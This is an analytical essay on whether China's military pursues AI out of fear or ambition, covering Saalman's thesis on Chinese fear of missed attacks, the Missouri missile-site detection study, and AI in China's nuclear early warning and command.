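China's military wanted to overtake the United States before it became interested in AI. *A Global Contest for Power and Influence* (2020), a report by the USCC, a commission of the US Congress, dates the PLA's emphasis on leapfrogging the United States in certain areas of warfare to 2004. Before that, China had concentrated on weapons that exploited American weaknesses. After the 1999 embassy bombing, it began a secret programme, the 995 Plan, which reportedly produced the DF-21D missile for attacking aircraft carriers. Jiang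 Zemin's reported guidance was to develop whatever the enemy feared most.

China could be expected to study American programmes, spend heavily on AI and tell its officers to hurry whether it feared falling behind or hoped to overtake the United States. Liu appealed to both motives when he urged the PLA to seize the opportunity and warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" Neither statements like this nor increased spending can show which motive was stronger.

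The two motives should lead to different choices about what to build. A planner who mainly feared an American attack would prioritize warning sensors, protected communications and ways to hide missiles. One who mainly hoped to overtake the United States would look for fields in which it had no decisive lead, even if they did not help China survive an attack. Kania finds the PLA seeking such fields, and gives the example of drone swarms that could overwhelm the defences of American aircraft carriers. But the PLA could also want such swarms to prepare for a war over Taiwan.

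Fear and ambition would also lead China to stop at different points. If fear were its only motive, China would be satisfied with parity, or with a deterrent that could survive whatever the United States built, and its drive to compete should ease if American programmes failed. If ambition drove it, China would continue past parity and might try harder if those programmes failed. The State Council's goal of world leadership by 2030 and Xi's call for innovation, which came before the Third Offset, are both evidence of ambition. The alarm in PLA writing about a new generational gap is evidence of fear, at least as a reason for haste.

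Many Chinese experts described AI as a unique chance to catch up with or surpass the United States while also worrying that the PLA was still behind, according to Bresnick's study of journal articles from 2020 to 2022. In *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, Chai and Hsieh (2024) of Taiwan's defence research institute likewise see a "window of opportunity" for China but expect it to remain behind in the short term.

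Distrust of officers is less evident in these writings. Kania thought AI might appeal to the PLA as a way around poorly trained personnel and commanders' reluctance to delegate. None of the articles that Pollpeter and Kerrigan examined proposed AI as a remedy for officers' failings, but a Chinese author would have good reason not to say so in print.

### The advantage of moving first

The State Council used "first-mover advantage" to mean developing AI before other countries and so leading in research and industry. Some military writers meant the advantage of striking first. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found writers who argued that AI would make this easier, including in a pre-emptive attack, by speeding up every step from gathering intelligence to making a decision.

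A small gain in speed can matter a great deal. In a hypothetical case, a crew needs 15 minutes to move a missile launcher. An attacker that takes 30 minutes to find the launcher and hit that spot will miss, but one that takes 10 minutes will destroy it. An attacker that can strike before the launcher moves therefore has a reason to strike early, and the defender has a reason not to wait.

A state can usually let a rival develop a weapon and then copy it, but waiting is dangerous if the first country to master AI can keep its lead and use it to strike before the other can respond. A state that believes this has to react to its rival's research projects and budgets, whatever the rival intends, because it may be too late to catch up once the weapon is in service. It will also want to be ahead, because the next advance could end parity. Fear and the wish to overtake then lead to the same policy,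 which the rival has reason to see as a threat. In 2021 a US national commission warned that China could become the world's leader in AI within a decade.

The strength of this reasoning depends on how long a lead lasts. Wang Peng and Shao Dan's point that technology spreads easily suggests that it may not last long. The country that invents a technology may also not be the first to understand how to use it. Kania recalls that the United States led in the information technologies of the late Cold War, but Soviet thinkers were the first to recognize how they would transform war. Some writers surveyed by Pollpeter and Kerrigan argued that cheap robots would help weak countries against strong ones. If so, they would help Taiwan against China as well as China against the United States.

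Chinese scholars disagree about how military AI affects nuclear deterrence. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), writing in a Peking University journal, argue that AI helps to preserve a fragile balance. In their view, it encourages decentralized networks, which are harder to destroy, and strengthens the conventional deterrence of great powers without disturbing nuclear stability. Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024), of Shanghai International Studies University, think AI will weaken nuclear deterrence because it is hard to trace and spreads easily. They also expect American military AI to push other states into similar changes, and they advise China to prepare.

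## Evidence that Chinese researchers fear a missed attack, 2018–2019

By the end of 2017, China's leaders had ordered the PLA to speed up its work on AI without mentioning any threat to the country's nuclear weapons. Saalman linked the two in *Fear of False Negatives*, published on 24 April 2018 in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An expert collection on the military applications of AI*. She developed the argument in a 2019 volume she edited for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

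Saalman thinks American analysts are often preoccupied with false positives, including alarms set off by accident or on purpose, while Chinese analysts worry much more about false negatives. They fear that China's sensors would fail to detect a stealthy, precise and very fast strike, leaving China no chance to counter it. Saalman finds similar misgivings in Russia.

Two other Bulletin articles from that month illustrate the American debate. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, began with Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of an American attack was false. Kania feared that an officer who simply trusted the system might have let a nuclear war begin. Lohn and Geist (2018), in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never directly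 controlled a weapon.

Planners who mainly fear a false alarm have reason to add checks and leave people time to think, while those who fear a missed attack more than a false alarm will want AI that can pick out faint signals and will want to shorten every step between detection and response. Saalman argues that fear of a missed attack may encourage China to use machine learning and automation in everything from launch on warning to missile guidance.

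### The 904 writings

Saalman's evidence was a preliminary review of 904 Chinese-language articles, papers and books on AI and autonomy. Some of the authors worked for China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, or for the tactical weapons division of the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, which builds missiles and rockets. Others worked at the PLA's National Defense University, an armoured forces academy, a naval aviation institute in Qingdao and a fibre-optics laboratory. Saalman names only some of the institutions, and none of those deals mainly with nuclear forces.

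Most of this research is on mundane problems such as detecting faults, training crews in simulators, modeling combat, and processing data from satellites and other sensors. Some PLA thinkers had written of a battlefield "singularity", but Saalman found that the term rarely appears in Chinese sources on actual military systems, and that when it does, it usually refers to American ideas.

None of these uses of AI is dangerous in itself. Saalman accepts that better reconnaissance and more reliable equipment could make China less nervous about a surprise attack. But she thinks China's insecurity also comes from its beliefs about US capabilities and intentions, which better equipment may not change.

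Some of her evidence for the fear comes from outside AI research. She cites a 2012 article in a Chinese defence journal, which called for China to build a strategic warning system faster, as evidence of China's doubts about its early warning. The article appeared five years before the State Council's AI plan, so enthusiasm for AI did not cause these doubts.

Saalman also points to the phrase "rapid response" in China's 2015 defence white paper. According to *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023), the white paper listed rapid response, early warning and command among the abilities China's nuclear forces needed to improve. The phrase is missing from the 2019 white paper, but Saalman says technical writing shows that the idea survives in practice. Technical writing is weaker evidence than an official document, because engineers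 may still be working on projects the government approved under an earlier policy.

Much of the research concerns unmanned aircraft and submarines. A director at the Shenyang Institute of Automation reportedly confirmed in 2018 that China was developing extra-large unmanned submarines, and Chinese experts discussed using swarms of small craft to hunt submarines and defeat air defences. Such craft could help China watch for an attack, but they would also be useful in a war over Taiwan. Saalman adds that AI lets China "exploit a new technological niche of excellence", a motive closer to wanting to overtake the United States than to fearing it.

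Richter and Tom state Saalman's finding more strongly than she does. They report that the researchers who wrote the 904 works were "primarily concerned with finding solutions for false negatives", or missed attacks. Saalman describes research on faults, simulators and sensor data, and where she lists its subjects, she does not count how many works discuss missed attacks. Richter and Tom add that Chinese researchers are also aware of the risk of false alarms.

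### Li Xiang and the loss of first-strike uncertainty

On 6 and 7 September 2018, SIPRI and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations held a workshop in Beijing on AI and nuclear risk. Experts attended from China, Japan, South Korea, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. In the workshop's scenarios, a pre-emptive attack was more likely to be a cyberattack than a nuclear strike.

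One of them, Li Xiang, described how American AI could threaten China's nuclear forces. China's deterrent depends on mobile missiles and on what Wu called first-strike uncertainty. Li observed that AI is good at recognizing patterns in still images, and that the United States could apply it to pictures from satellites and long-range drones. By studying many pictures over time, American analysts could learn the rules China follows in deploying its missiles, the routes the launchers take and the places they fire from. That knowledge would remove the uncertainty and make the United States more confident that it could destroy China's missiles in a first strike.

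China would then have to keep its weapons at a higher level of alert. Each side would have more reason to strike first, and Li thought the risk of nuclear conflict would rise. He expected AI to have similar effects at sea, where it could pick out the sound of a missile submarine. It could also make missile defences better at recognizing targets and calculating their paths.

Saalman presents Li's argument as an echo of the fear of false negatives, in which China's own sensors miss an attack, but Li is worried that American sensors will find China's missiles before the attack begins. The two dangers make each other worse. If the United States knows where China's launchers are, they are less likely to survive an attack without warning, so China's ability to retaliate may depend on seeing the attack in time.

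Most of Li's proposed remedies also involve hiding nuclear forces. He suggests that the weaker nuclear power consider using AI to time missile movements to avoid reconnaissance satellites, to improve camouflage and deception, and to make submarines quieter. He also recommends that China and the United States exchange information about their plans for AI and recognize their mutual vulnerability.

Li also takes false alarms seriously. He retells the Petrov incident, warns that a fully automated command system could start a war by accident, and concludes that people must keep ultimate control. Another Chinese contributor, Jiang Tianjiao, worries that autonomous weapons would increase the risk of an accidental launch. Chinese and American fears therefore differ at most in emphasis.

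### The University of Missouri's search for missile sites

Li's main example of the danger was an American experiment. *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) tested whether software could speed up the search for air-defence sites in satellite images. According to Li, a model trained on 2,200 images took 42 minutes to find positions that a person would need nearly 60 hours to find, with an accuracy of about 90 per cent. These figures come from the study, but Li's summary overstates what the software could do.

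The team at the University of Missouri chose about 94,000 square kilometres of land on China's south-east coast, opposite Taiwan. The area contained 16 air-defence sites, 14 of which the team knew from public sources. Three students with several hundred hours' experience with satellite images first searched it by eye. They took about 60 hours on average, and all three found the two sites the team had not known about.

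For the assisted search, the team trained a neural network on images of only 94 Chinese sites, all outside the search area, and on 376 images of the surrounding countryside. The team rotated, mirrored and shifted these images to produce about 4.5 million training examples. The 2,200 images that Li mentions belonged to a separate worldwide test.

The network then examined nearly 20 million overlapping squares of land, each 256 metres across, and scored how closely each resembled a missile site. A second program grouped the high-scoring squares into about 2,100 candidate locations, which together covered 0.15 per cent of the area. Finally, four people with no experience of satellite images accepted or rejected each candidate. This last step took 42 minutes. Before it, the team had needed about 23 hours to prepare its data and train the network, and processing the images had taken the computers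 about 13 hours.

The figure of 90 per cent is an F1 score for human searchers, not the accuracy of the network. An F1 score combines the share of real sites that a searcher found with the share of reported sites that were real. Experienced students searching by eye averaged 90.0 per cent, and beginners using the software averaged 89.9 per cent. The software saved a great deal of labour and let beginners match experienced searchers, but it did not make the results more accurate.

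| | Search by eye | Assisted search |
|---|---|---|
| Searchers | 3 with experience | 4 beginners |
| Average human time | about 60 hours | 42 minutes |
| Computer processing of the images | none | about 13 hours |
| Average F1 score | 90.0% | 89.9% |

In the experiment, more than 99 per cent of the software's 2,100 candidates were false, and reviewers had to reject them. The software also missed one of the 16 sites. The network had recognized it with 99.999 per cent confidence, but the grouping program discarded the detection because there were no others next to it, so the reviewers never saw it.

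### Fixed sites and moving launchers

Air-defence sites suit this method well. A site usually has four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post, joined by roads, and can be more than 200 metres across. Sites also stay in place, so an old image is often as useful as a new one, and the team could use a commercial map made from existing satellite images. The Chinese sites resembled one another, which is probably why the network trained on 94 of them did better in tests than the one trained on sites from around the world.

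A nuclear missile launcher is a single vehicle with no ring of pads to identify it by, and its crew can move or hide it soon after a satellite photographs it. More computers could cut the 13 hours of processing to minutes, but a satellite would still have to photograph the launcher's current location.

The Missouri team had this problem with air-defence launchers, which are also vehicles. Crews move them between sites and sometimes keep them in nearby buildings, so the team often could not tell from a single image whether a site was in use. It counted any site with a recognizable layout, whether or not missiles were there. The study therefore shows that software can help find places where missiles might be fired from, which is much easier than finding the missiles. Li acknowledged that the method had trouble with camouflaged positions.

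Even so, the experiment lends some support to Li's argument. Garrisons, tunnel entrances and prepared launch positions do not move, and a country that had found most of them would have fewer places to watch. Li's concern about deployment rules and routes suggests such a gradual narrowing of the search. The Missouri researchers continued to improve the method. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) had networks detect a site's separate components and then combined the results, but they were still looking for fixed sites.

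Li cited a source closer to his subject, a June 2018 Reuters report on a secret Pentagon AI programme to find hidden nuclear missiles. He used it only for a remark by General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, about keeping humans in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Anxiety as a cause of escalation

A threat that Chinese researchers overestimate can still affect how China behaves. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, argued in the SIPRI volume that "psychological anxiety" can itself escalate a conflict. Much of this anxiety comes from real or perceived gaps between countries in AI and nuclear strength. For example, if Chinese commanders believed that American software could track their launchers, they might disperse the launchers at the first sign of a crisis. American commanders could mistake this movement for preparations to attack.

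Cai also wanted a broader definition of strategic stability, which most analysts understand as each side's confidence that the other cannot disable its nuclear deterrent. In her view, nuclear weapons can reliably protect a country only against a large-scale attack on its mainland. She would therefore include conventional forces, along with technical, behavioural and institutional factors. Her theory applies to any nuclear-armed state and explains how a Chinese fear could do harm, but it is not evidence that China's leaders have that fear.

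### Neural networks in hypersonic gliders

Saalman contributed a chapter on hypersonic gliders that fits her thesis less well. She reviewed more than 300 articles from Chinese universities and military institutes, adding to a database of 3,000 papers on hypersonic technology and AI. Some authors were Rocket Force engineers. Many wanted to use neural networks to keep a glider under control.

An autopilot normally depends on equations that predict how a craft will respond to its controls. At hypersonic speed the response changes very quickly, and engineers cannot measure all of it in advance. In simplified form, the motion of a glider is

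rate of change of x = f(x) + g(x)u

where x stands for the glider's speed, height and angles, u for the commands to its controls, and f and g for the way it responds. Engineers know f only roughly, so they use a neural network to estimate it as a weighted sum:

f(x) ≈ w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₙφₙ(x)

Several Chinese teams used radial basis function networks, in which each φ is a bell-shaped function that is large only near one particular flight condition. During flight, the autopilot compares the glider's actual motion with the motion it predicted and adjusts the weights, w, to reduce the difference.

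A network of this kind helps a glider turn without losing control, which helps it get past missile defences. It does not help detect an attack. Getting past defences would be useful for retaliation, since Chinese experts had long feared that American defences would stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, but it would be equally useful for striking first.

Saalman saw a move towards offence in Chinese articles on gliders. Ten years earlier, they had concentrated on countermeasures, but only one of the hundreds in her new survey dealt explicitly with interception. Five Chinese researchers wrote in 2018 that gliders were needed to defeat the layered defences around targets such as aircraft carrier groups and strategic command centres. Carriers would be important targets in a war over Taiwan, so this reasoning fits preparation for conventional war at least as well as fear of a nuclear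 strike. Saalman nevertheless thought the gliders might well carry nuclear warheads in future, and her conversations with PLA generals and admirals reinforced this view.

Saalman cited some papers' discussion of "global approximation" for hypersonic systems as a sign that China wanted gliders with more than regional range. In the mathematics of neural networks, this phrase usually means that a network can imitate a function over its whole range of inputs. If the Chinese engineers used it in that sense, it had nothing to do with how far a missile could fly.

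### Better reconnaissance as reassurance

Saalman accepts that better reconnaissance can also reassure a state. A government that can see that no attack is coming has less reason to raise its alert level or fire early. AI could therefore ease the fear she describes, because better sensors would make China less likely to miss an attack.

The Nautilus Institute's *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges* suggests that some new technologies could give China more confidence in its nuclear command system and so make it more stable, though complex and untested ones could increase the danger of miscalculation. Even Li gave a reassuring example, in which a navy that can recognize a missile submarine is less likely to sink one by mistake while hunting other submarines in a conventional war.

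This hope and Li's fear conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different uses of AI. China would be reassured if it could detect American missiles more reliably, and alarmed if the United States could track Chinese launchers more closely. Both may happen at once, since similar software can do either job. Whether China is more reassured or more alarmed depends largely on which country improves faster, and in 2018 the United States had better satellites and sensors.

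Su and Yuan found Chinese experts divided along similar lines. Some hoped AI would reduce the risk of being caught off guard. Others feared that a country with better AI could cast doubt on a weaker one's ability to retaliate, which might tempt the weaker country to strike first. A third group doubted that AI would change much soon, because finding another great power's nuclear weapons is far harder in practice than in theory. They expected enough weapons to survive an attack and get through missile defences, and thought AI would matter more in conventional war.

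### From technical papers to state motive

The sceptics show that not all Chinese experts feared American AI. Saalman's comparison between the two countries also has a problem, because it sets Chinese writings, many of them by engineers, against the worries of American military analysts. Engineers everywhere try to reduce missed detections, so a fairer test would compare Chinese engineers with American ones, and Chinese strategists with American ones. If the difference remained, it would be much better evidence of a national fear.

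Even a real difference among researchers would not show what the leadership wants. An author may mention an American threat because it worries the PLA or because it helps justify a grant. Saalman lists state research programmes that paid for work on AI and autonomy, which shows that the government wanted the technology. But several, such as the 863 high-technology programme, supported many kinds of research and had no particular connection with nuclear warning.

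American analysts have made worse mistakes with Chinese sources. According to Kulacki, cited in Mother Jones' *Hyping the China Threat*, US assessments drew on a tabloid essay and the work of an amateur weapons enthusiast, and wrongly attributed both to the Chinese government. The Chinese authors Saalman cites worked for universities, arms makers and military institutes, so their writing is far better evidence of what Chinese researchers were working on, though not of what the Central Military Commission had decided.

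Chinese fears are also hard to separate from American ones, because much of this literature borrows from abroad. Saalman recalls that, a decade earlier, research on AI in East Asia simply cited Western works from the early 1990s. By 2019 Chinese engineers were developing their own models, but strategists still relied heavily on foreign writing. Li's discussion of strategic weapons cites seven works, of which only Wu's is by a Chinese author. Li was writing for an international volume, so his sources may not be typical. However, Su and Yuan found two PLA analysts whose list of nuclear uses for AI followed a 2019 article by James Johnson in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*.

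In a text that Su and Yuan quote, Chinese authors attribute to the United States the belief that a "generational gap" in technology allows a strong country to blackmail a weak one or carry out a technological surprise attack. But Kania had reported the same fear, in almost the same words, as the PLA's own.

A Chinese article that repeats an American argument is weak evidence of a distinctively Chinese fear, and American analysts who cite it may only be reading their own views repeated. The fear can still be sincere, because the United States is the country most likely to attack China's missiles and American publications are a sensible place to learn how it might do so.

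Anyone who repeated Saalman's review today would have a more filtered sample. War on the Rocks reports that in February 2025 China's internet regulator restricted who may publish about the PLA online and what they may publish.

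## Early warning, nuclear command and faster retaliation since 2015

Early warning counterstrike, in which China would fire back before an enemy's missiles land, is one response to the fear of missing an attack. Since 2015 China has built much of the equipment needed for this, but its government has never said it would launch on warning.

### From textbook to white paper

The Academy of Military Science's 2013 textbook allowed the PLA to retaliate before incoming nuclear missiles explode, but only once it has truly established that an enemy has fired them at China, according to a passage quoted by Cheng. The textbook presented this as compatible with no first use. It was advice from military scholars. The 2015 defence white paper carried more authority and made better early warning and rapid response official aims, but it did not commit China to launching before impact.

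Researchers at the Rocket Force University of Engineering took up the idea of early warning counterstrike in several papers between 2016 and 2020. They called it a "new form" of active defence and tried to calculate how much each kind of equipment would contribute to it. Part of its appeal was that China would no longer have to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating.

The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* omits early warning counterstrike but calls for the missile force to keep a relatively high state of alert in ordinary times. Cheng infers that China wants to be able to launch quickly without committing itself to launch before impact. But the change from the 2013 edition may only reflect different authors, since the 2013 book came from the Academy of Military Science and the 2020 one from National Defense University Press. Richter and Tom point out that the 2020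 book treats rapid response as essential and has very little on false alarms.

Official documents leave open whether China would retaliate once an enemy launches or only after the warheads explode. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) promised "striking only after being attacked". China's report to a nuclear treaty conference in April 2026 was no clearer, promising a counterstrike if the country "suffers a nuclear attack". Fu Cong, a former head of arms control at the foreign ministry, has said that launch on warning would violate no first use, and has called on all nuclear states to abandon it. Chinese diplomats and PLA scholars have contradicted each other in public on this point. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) found that the white paper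 gave only a limited view of the reasons for China's build-up.

### Silos and submarines

In March 2020 China began building three fields of missile silos in its northern deserts, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. It is also adding 30 silos for its older DF-5 missiles. Kristensen and colleagues consider these silos and the new bases for mobile missiles to be the largest expansion ever of China's nuclear arsenal.

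Silos cannot move or hide, so they make more sense for a country that fears surprise attack if their crews can fire before the enemy's warheads arrive. Even without early warning, silos can protect a deterrent by using up an attacker's weapons. If the United States aimed two warheads at each of the 320 desert silos, it would need 640, more than a third of the 1,770 it has deployed. The silos' location suggests that China also considered the risk of conventional attack. The fields lie deeper inland than nearly all of its other known intercontinental missile bases, and American conventional cruise missiles cannot reach them.

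The strongest claims about the silos come from the Pentagon's December 2025 report on Chinese military power, quoted in *World's Fastest Nuclear Force Ramp-Up* (Erickson, 2025). The Pentagon thinks China has probably loaded more than 100 of the silos with solid-fuel missiles, and that these missiles are very likely meant for early warning counterstrike. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no widespread loading, though it could have happened unobserved. Even a loaded missile may not carry a warhead in peacetime. US intelligence reported in early 2024 that corruption had left some silos with faulty lids, so those silos may not have worked at first. That spring, crews put covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably to repair the silos.

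PLA training gives some evidence of how the missiles would be used. In December 2024 the PLA launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. A force that hopes to fire before it is hit would need this skill to empty many silos within minutes. In an exercise in November 2021, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. The standard drill was to evacuate, but the commander ordered an immediate launch. It is unclear from Chinese accounts whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear or conventional.

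Kristensen and colleagues warn against treating all this as proof of a new posture. China may want to disperse its forces and launch quickly in a crisis without intending to fire on warning. For decades it has planned to arm its DF-5s in a crisis and launch them before an enemy could destroy them. The United States and Russia also keep silo-based missiles and warning systems for this purpose, and both call the arrangement stabilizing.

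Missile submarines can relieve the pressure to retaliate quickly if an enemy cannot find them. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine launched what analysts believe was a JL-2 missile, which came down in the Pacific more than 7,200 kilometres away. It was the first test of the JL-2 at its maximum range. But the JL-2 cannot reach the continental United States from waters near China, and the Pentagon estimates that the longer-range JL-3 has already replaced it on patrol. The test therefore gave China practice in launching from a submarine but did not extend the range at which its submarines can strike.

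Even the JL-3, with a range of about 10,000 kilometres, can hit only the north-western part of the continental United States from northern Chinese waters. It cannot reach any of the continental United States from the South China Sea, where China bases its missile submarines. The submarines are also noisier than American and Russian ones, so China would probably keep them in protected waters during a war. For now, China's ability to strike most American cities depends largely on its land-based missiles.

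### Radars and infrared satellites

In 2019, Cunningham wrote that China's warning system was limited to radars on its own territory. China has since added satellites that detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust. Cheng counts three, while the Pentagon estimates there were five by early 2025. China calls them communications satellites, but it has published so little about them that Cheng doubts their use is purely civilian.

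The radars are large phased arrays, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. Known sites include Korla in the far west, Huanan County in the north-east and Linan District near the east coast. According to the Pentagon, they can detect ballistic missiles thousands of kilometres away and probably confirm an alert from the satellites.

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly from the United States to China. The Pentagon report suggests that Chinese satellites can detect one within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Radar can confirm the launch only much later, because the missile must first rise above the radar's horizon. A warhead detected by radar 3,000 kilometres from its target and moving at 7 kilometres a second would arrive in about seven minutes. Radars near the border give silos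 far inland somewhat longer, but waiting for radar confirmation still uses up much of the time gained by satellite detection. Hans Kristensen, cited by Cheng, thinks Chinese leaders would have only a couple of minutes to deliberate.

Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, conclude that China has everything it needs for a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture, including sensors that can detect and track a nuclear strike. Their finding concerns capability and does not show that the Central Military Commission has ordered anyone to launch on warning.

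### From the first signal to the launch order

Xi holds the ultimate authority to launch, according to The Washington Times (2024). Saalman writes that command decisions are made in the Joint Operations Command Centre in Beijing. A nuclear order would probably bypass the PLA's regional commands, but their joint posts collect and analyse sensor data for early warning. Until 2024 the PLA's Strategic Support Force ran the large radars. Its dissolution that year probably gave the Central Military Commission closer control of them.

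Kristensen and colleagues describe six stages from ordinary readiness to a launch. Three alert levels follow ordinary readiness, and the highest lets designated base commanders launch once they receive a formal order. A preparatory order then sets the timing and sends mobile units to their launch sites, and a final order authorizes the use of nuclear weapons. A force that stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles could hardly complete this sequence in half an hour. For most of the force, early warning counterstrike would work only if China had foreseen a possible attack and raised its alert level in advance, so China would still depend on what Wu calls strategic warning.

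AI could be used at several points in this process, starting with the raw signal. In 2019, researchers at the PLA's Air Force Early Warning Academy studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites, and in 2020 they reviewed ways to suppress them. In 2021, three other Chinese researchers proposed combining several scans, using software that predicts where a real missile should appear next and looks for it there. If stray noise has a one in ten chance of appearing in the right place on any scan, it has only a one in a thousand chance of doing so on three scans in a row, though each extra scan takes time.

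Once sensors have found a moving object, someone has to decide what it is. Software can compare its speed, path, heat and radar reflection with those of known missiles. Fusion combines the measurements of several sensors into one judgment. In studies from 2017 and 2018, PLA-affiliated researchers tried to do this with AI-assisted models. Researchers linked to the Korla Missile Test Complex designed a recognition system intended to make the process faster and more automatic.

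AI could also advise the people who receive the warning. According to China Brief, Chinese scholars writing in 2021 expected it to suggest possible responses to nuclear and non-nuclear threats. They worried that commanders would otherwise have more information than they could handle. AI is less necessary for sending orders, because software can deliver a message without interpreting it. China already had an automated network in 2019 that let its top leaders skip levels of command. The Nautilus Institute nevertheless includes secure communications among the nuclear tasks for which the PLA might use AI and other new technologies, along with early warning, decision support and targeting.

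The roles of AI in China's early warning and nuclear command are mostly possibilities. Saalman's survey lists radars and early-warning platforms among the Chinese systems that use AI for situational awareness, but much of its evidence comes from technical journals, the media and industry. China has published almost nothing official on AI in nuclear command. Outsiders cannot tell how much such software influences a warning that reaches Beijing.

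Lack of data limits all of these uses. No country has recordings of a large nuclear attack to train a model on, so engineers must rely on missile tests and simulations. A network trained this way may do well on simulated attacks and fail on a real one that looks different. Some Chinese experts have raised this problem. They also fear that an enemy could hide or display forces to mislead the software, or fake a video of a leader to deceive another country's intelligence service.

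### Two sensors or one verdict

Dual phenomenology is a rule that two physically different kinds of sensor must each confirm an attack before a state retaliates. The United States relies mainly on infrared satellites and radars for this. A false alarm from one is unlikely to appear on the other, because a reflection that triggers an infrared sensor should not trigger a radar.

Richter and Tom argue that China probably lacks this safeguard and that its interest in sensor fusion makes the safeguard harder to maintain. If software combines the data into a single assessment, an officer may not be able to tell whether the satellite and the radar each detected a missile, or whether a strong signal from one outweighed a weak or missing signal from the other. With only minutes left, the officer may accept a high-confidence assessment without checking it.

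Fusion can produce a convincing warning from a faint heat signal and a faint radar track that may each be too weak to trigger an alarm. A fused system can also keep working if one sensor fails. Planners who fear missing an attack, as Saalman thinks many in China do, have strong reasons to want both. Dual phenomenology gives up some of this sensitivity in exchange for a separate check.

In *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, Korda (2026) writes that China appears to be developing an early-warning system much like the American and Russian ones, which depend on dual phenomenology. This assumes the Pentagon is right that Chinese radars can corroborate satellite alerts.

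Korda disagrees with Richter and Tom mostly about what counts as evidence. Korda relies on the equipment, which would let China require two confirmations but does not show that China does so. Richter and Tom cite research that shows what interests PLA engineers, but not what the Central Military Commission requires. Those studies could also serve missile defence, where recognizing a warhead quickly is useful even if nobody intends to launch a nuclear weapon. Richter and Tom accept that fusion and dual phenomenology can coexist, for example if fused results only advise officers who also see each sensor's own assessment. Signs of such a system would include separate algorithms for each type of sensor and more discussion of false alarms among China's leaders. Richter and Tom find few of these signs, but a government could easily keep its launch rules out of technical journals.

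Richter and Tom also mention an official at a Rocket Force research academy who was praised for removing security measures that slowed command and control. They cite a November 2025 US National Defense University publication, but do not say who praised the official or what the measures were. The measures may have had nothing to do with confirming an attack, so the case is only a hint that the Rocket Force values speed over some safeguards.

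Dual phenomenology works best against ballistic missiles, whose engines give off a lot of heat. Cruise missiles and bombers are much harder for satellites to detect, and many can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. A Chinese expert argued in 2022 that nobody can tell which kind of warhead a Tomahawk cruise missile carries once it is in flight, and that this could push a country towards using nuclear weapons first. Better sensors could confirm that such a missile was coming without showing whether the attack was nuclear, and China's no-first-use pledge depends on that distinction.

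### How much a second alarm adds

A simple calculation shows why the independence of the sensors matters. The numbers are invented. Suppose that officers have to judge a possible attack many times, and that the attack is real in 1 of 10,000 cases. A sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the other cases. The chance that an alarm is real is then

P(attack | alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

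Even with a sensor this good, an alarm would mean only a 9 per cent chance of attack, because attacks are so rare that false alarms would outnumber true ones ten to one.

Now suppose that a second sensor is equally good and that both must report an attack. If their errors are independent, both give a false alarm in only one in a million harmless cases, and a double alarm is real 99 per cent of the time. But the share of missed attacks rises from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, because an attack is now missed if either sensor fails to detect it. A planner who feared a missed attack above all might therefore object to the rule.

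In the third case, a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that affects both, such as a software fault or a cyberattack. The table shows what would happen in 100 million cases, of which 10,000 are real attacks.

| | Real attacks reported | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 9,900 | 99,990 | 9% | 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 9,801 | about 100 | 99% | 2% |
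| Two sensors that share a tenth of their false alarms | 9,801 | about 10,080 | 49% | 2% |

If the sensors' errors overlap even modestly, an alarm from both is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Fusion software could create such an overlap if one model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, because a mistake in that model can make two independent sensors appear to agree. Better software might still reduce the total number of false alarms, so whether fusion makes a system safer depends on whether it removes more errors than it causes the sensors to share.

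The result also depends on how likely leaders think an attack is before the alarm sounds. If a crisis persuades them that the chance is 1 in 100, a single alarm from the same sensor raises it to 91 per cent. Leaders who already fear a surprise attack have more reason to believe an alarm, but if their fear is mistaken, they will believe a false alarm just as readily.

### The case against automated retaliation

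A fully automatic system would remove people from this judgment. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter. By most accounts, the system would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Historians still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it.

Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to have an automated retaliation system. In 2021 an expert writing in the PLA's official newspaper used nuclear false alarms from 1980 and 1983 to argue against such a system. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that higher readiness among all the major powers would make false alarms more likely, which Richter and Tom read as indirect criticism of China's own posture. Xi agreed with President Biden in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

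The way China organizes its nuclear forces is better evidence of whether it would automate a launch than newspaper articles are. A machine that could launch without the leaders' consent would defeat the purpose of storing warheads apart from missiles. Cheng expects Xi to be reluctant to delegate launch authority even to officers. The greater danger is that people will still make the final decision but will rely on a computer's assessment of combined warning data, with no time to question it.

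### Confidence in the second strike

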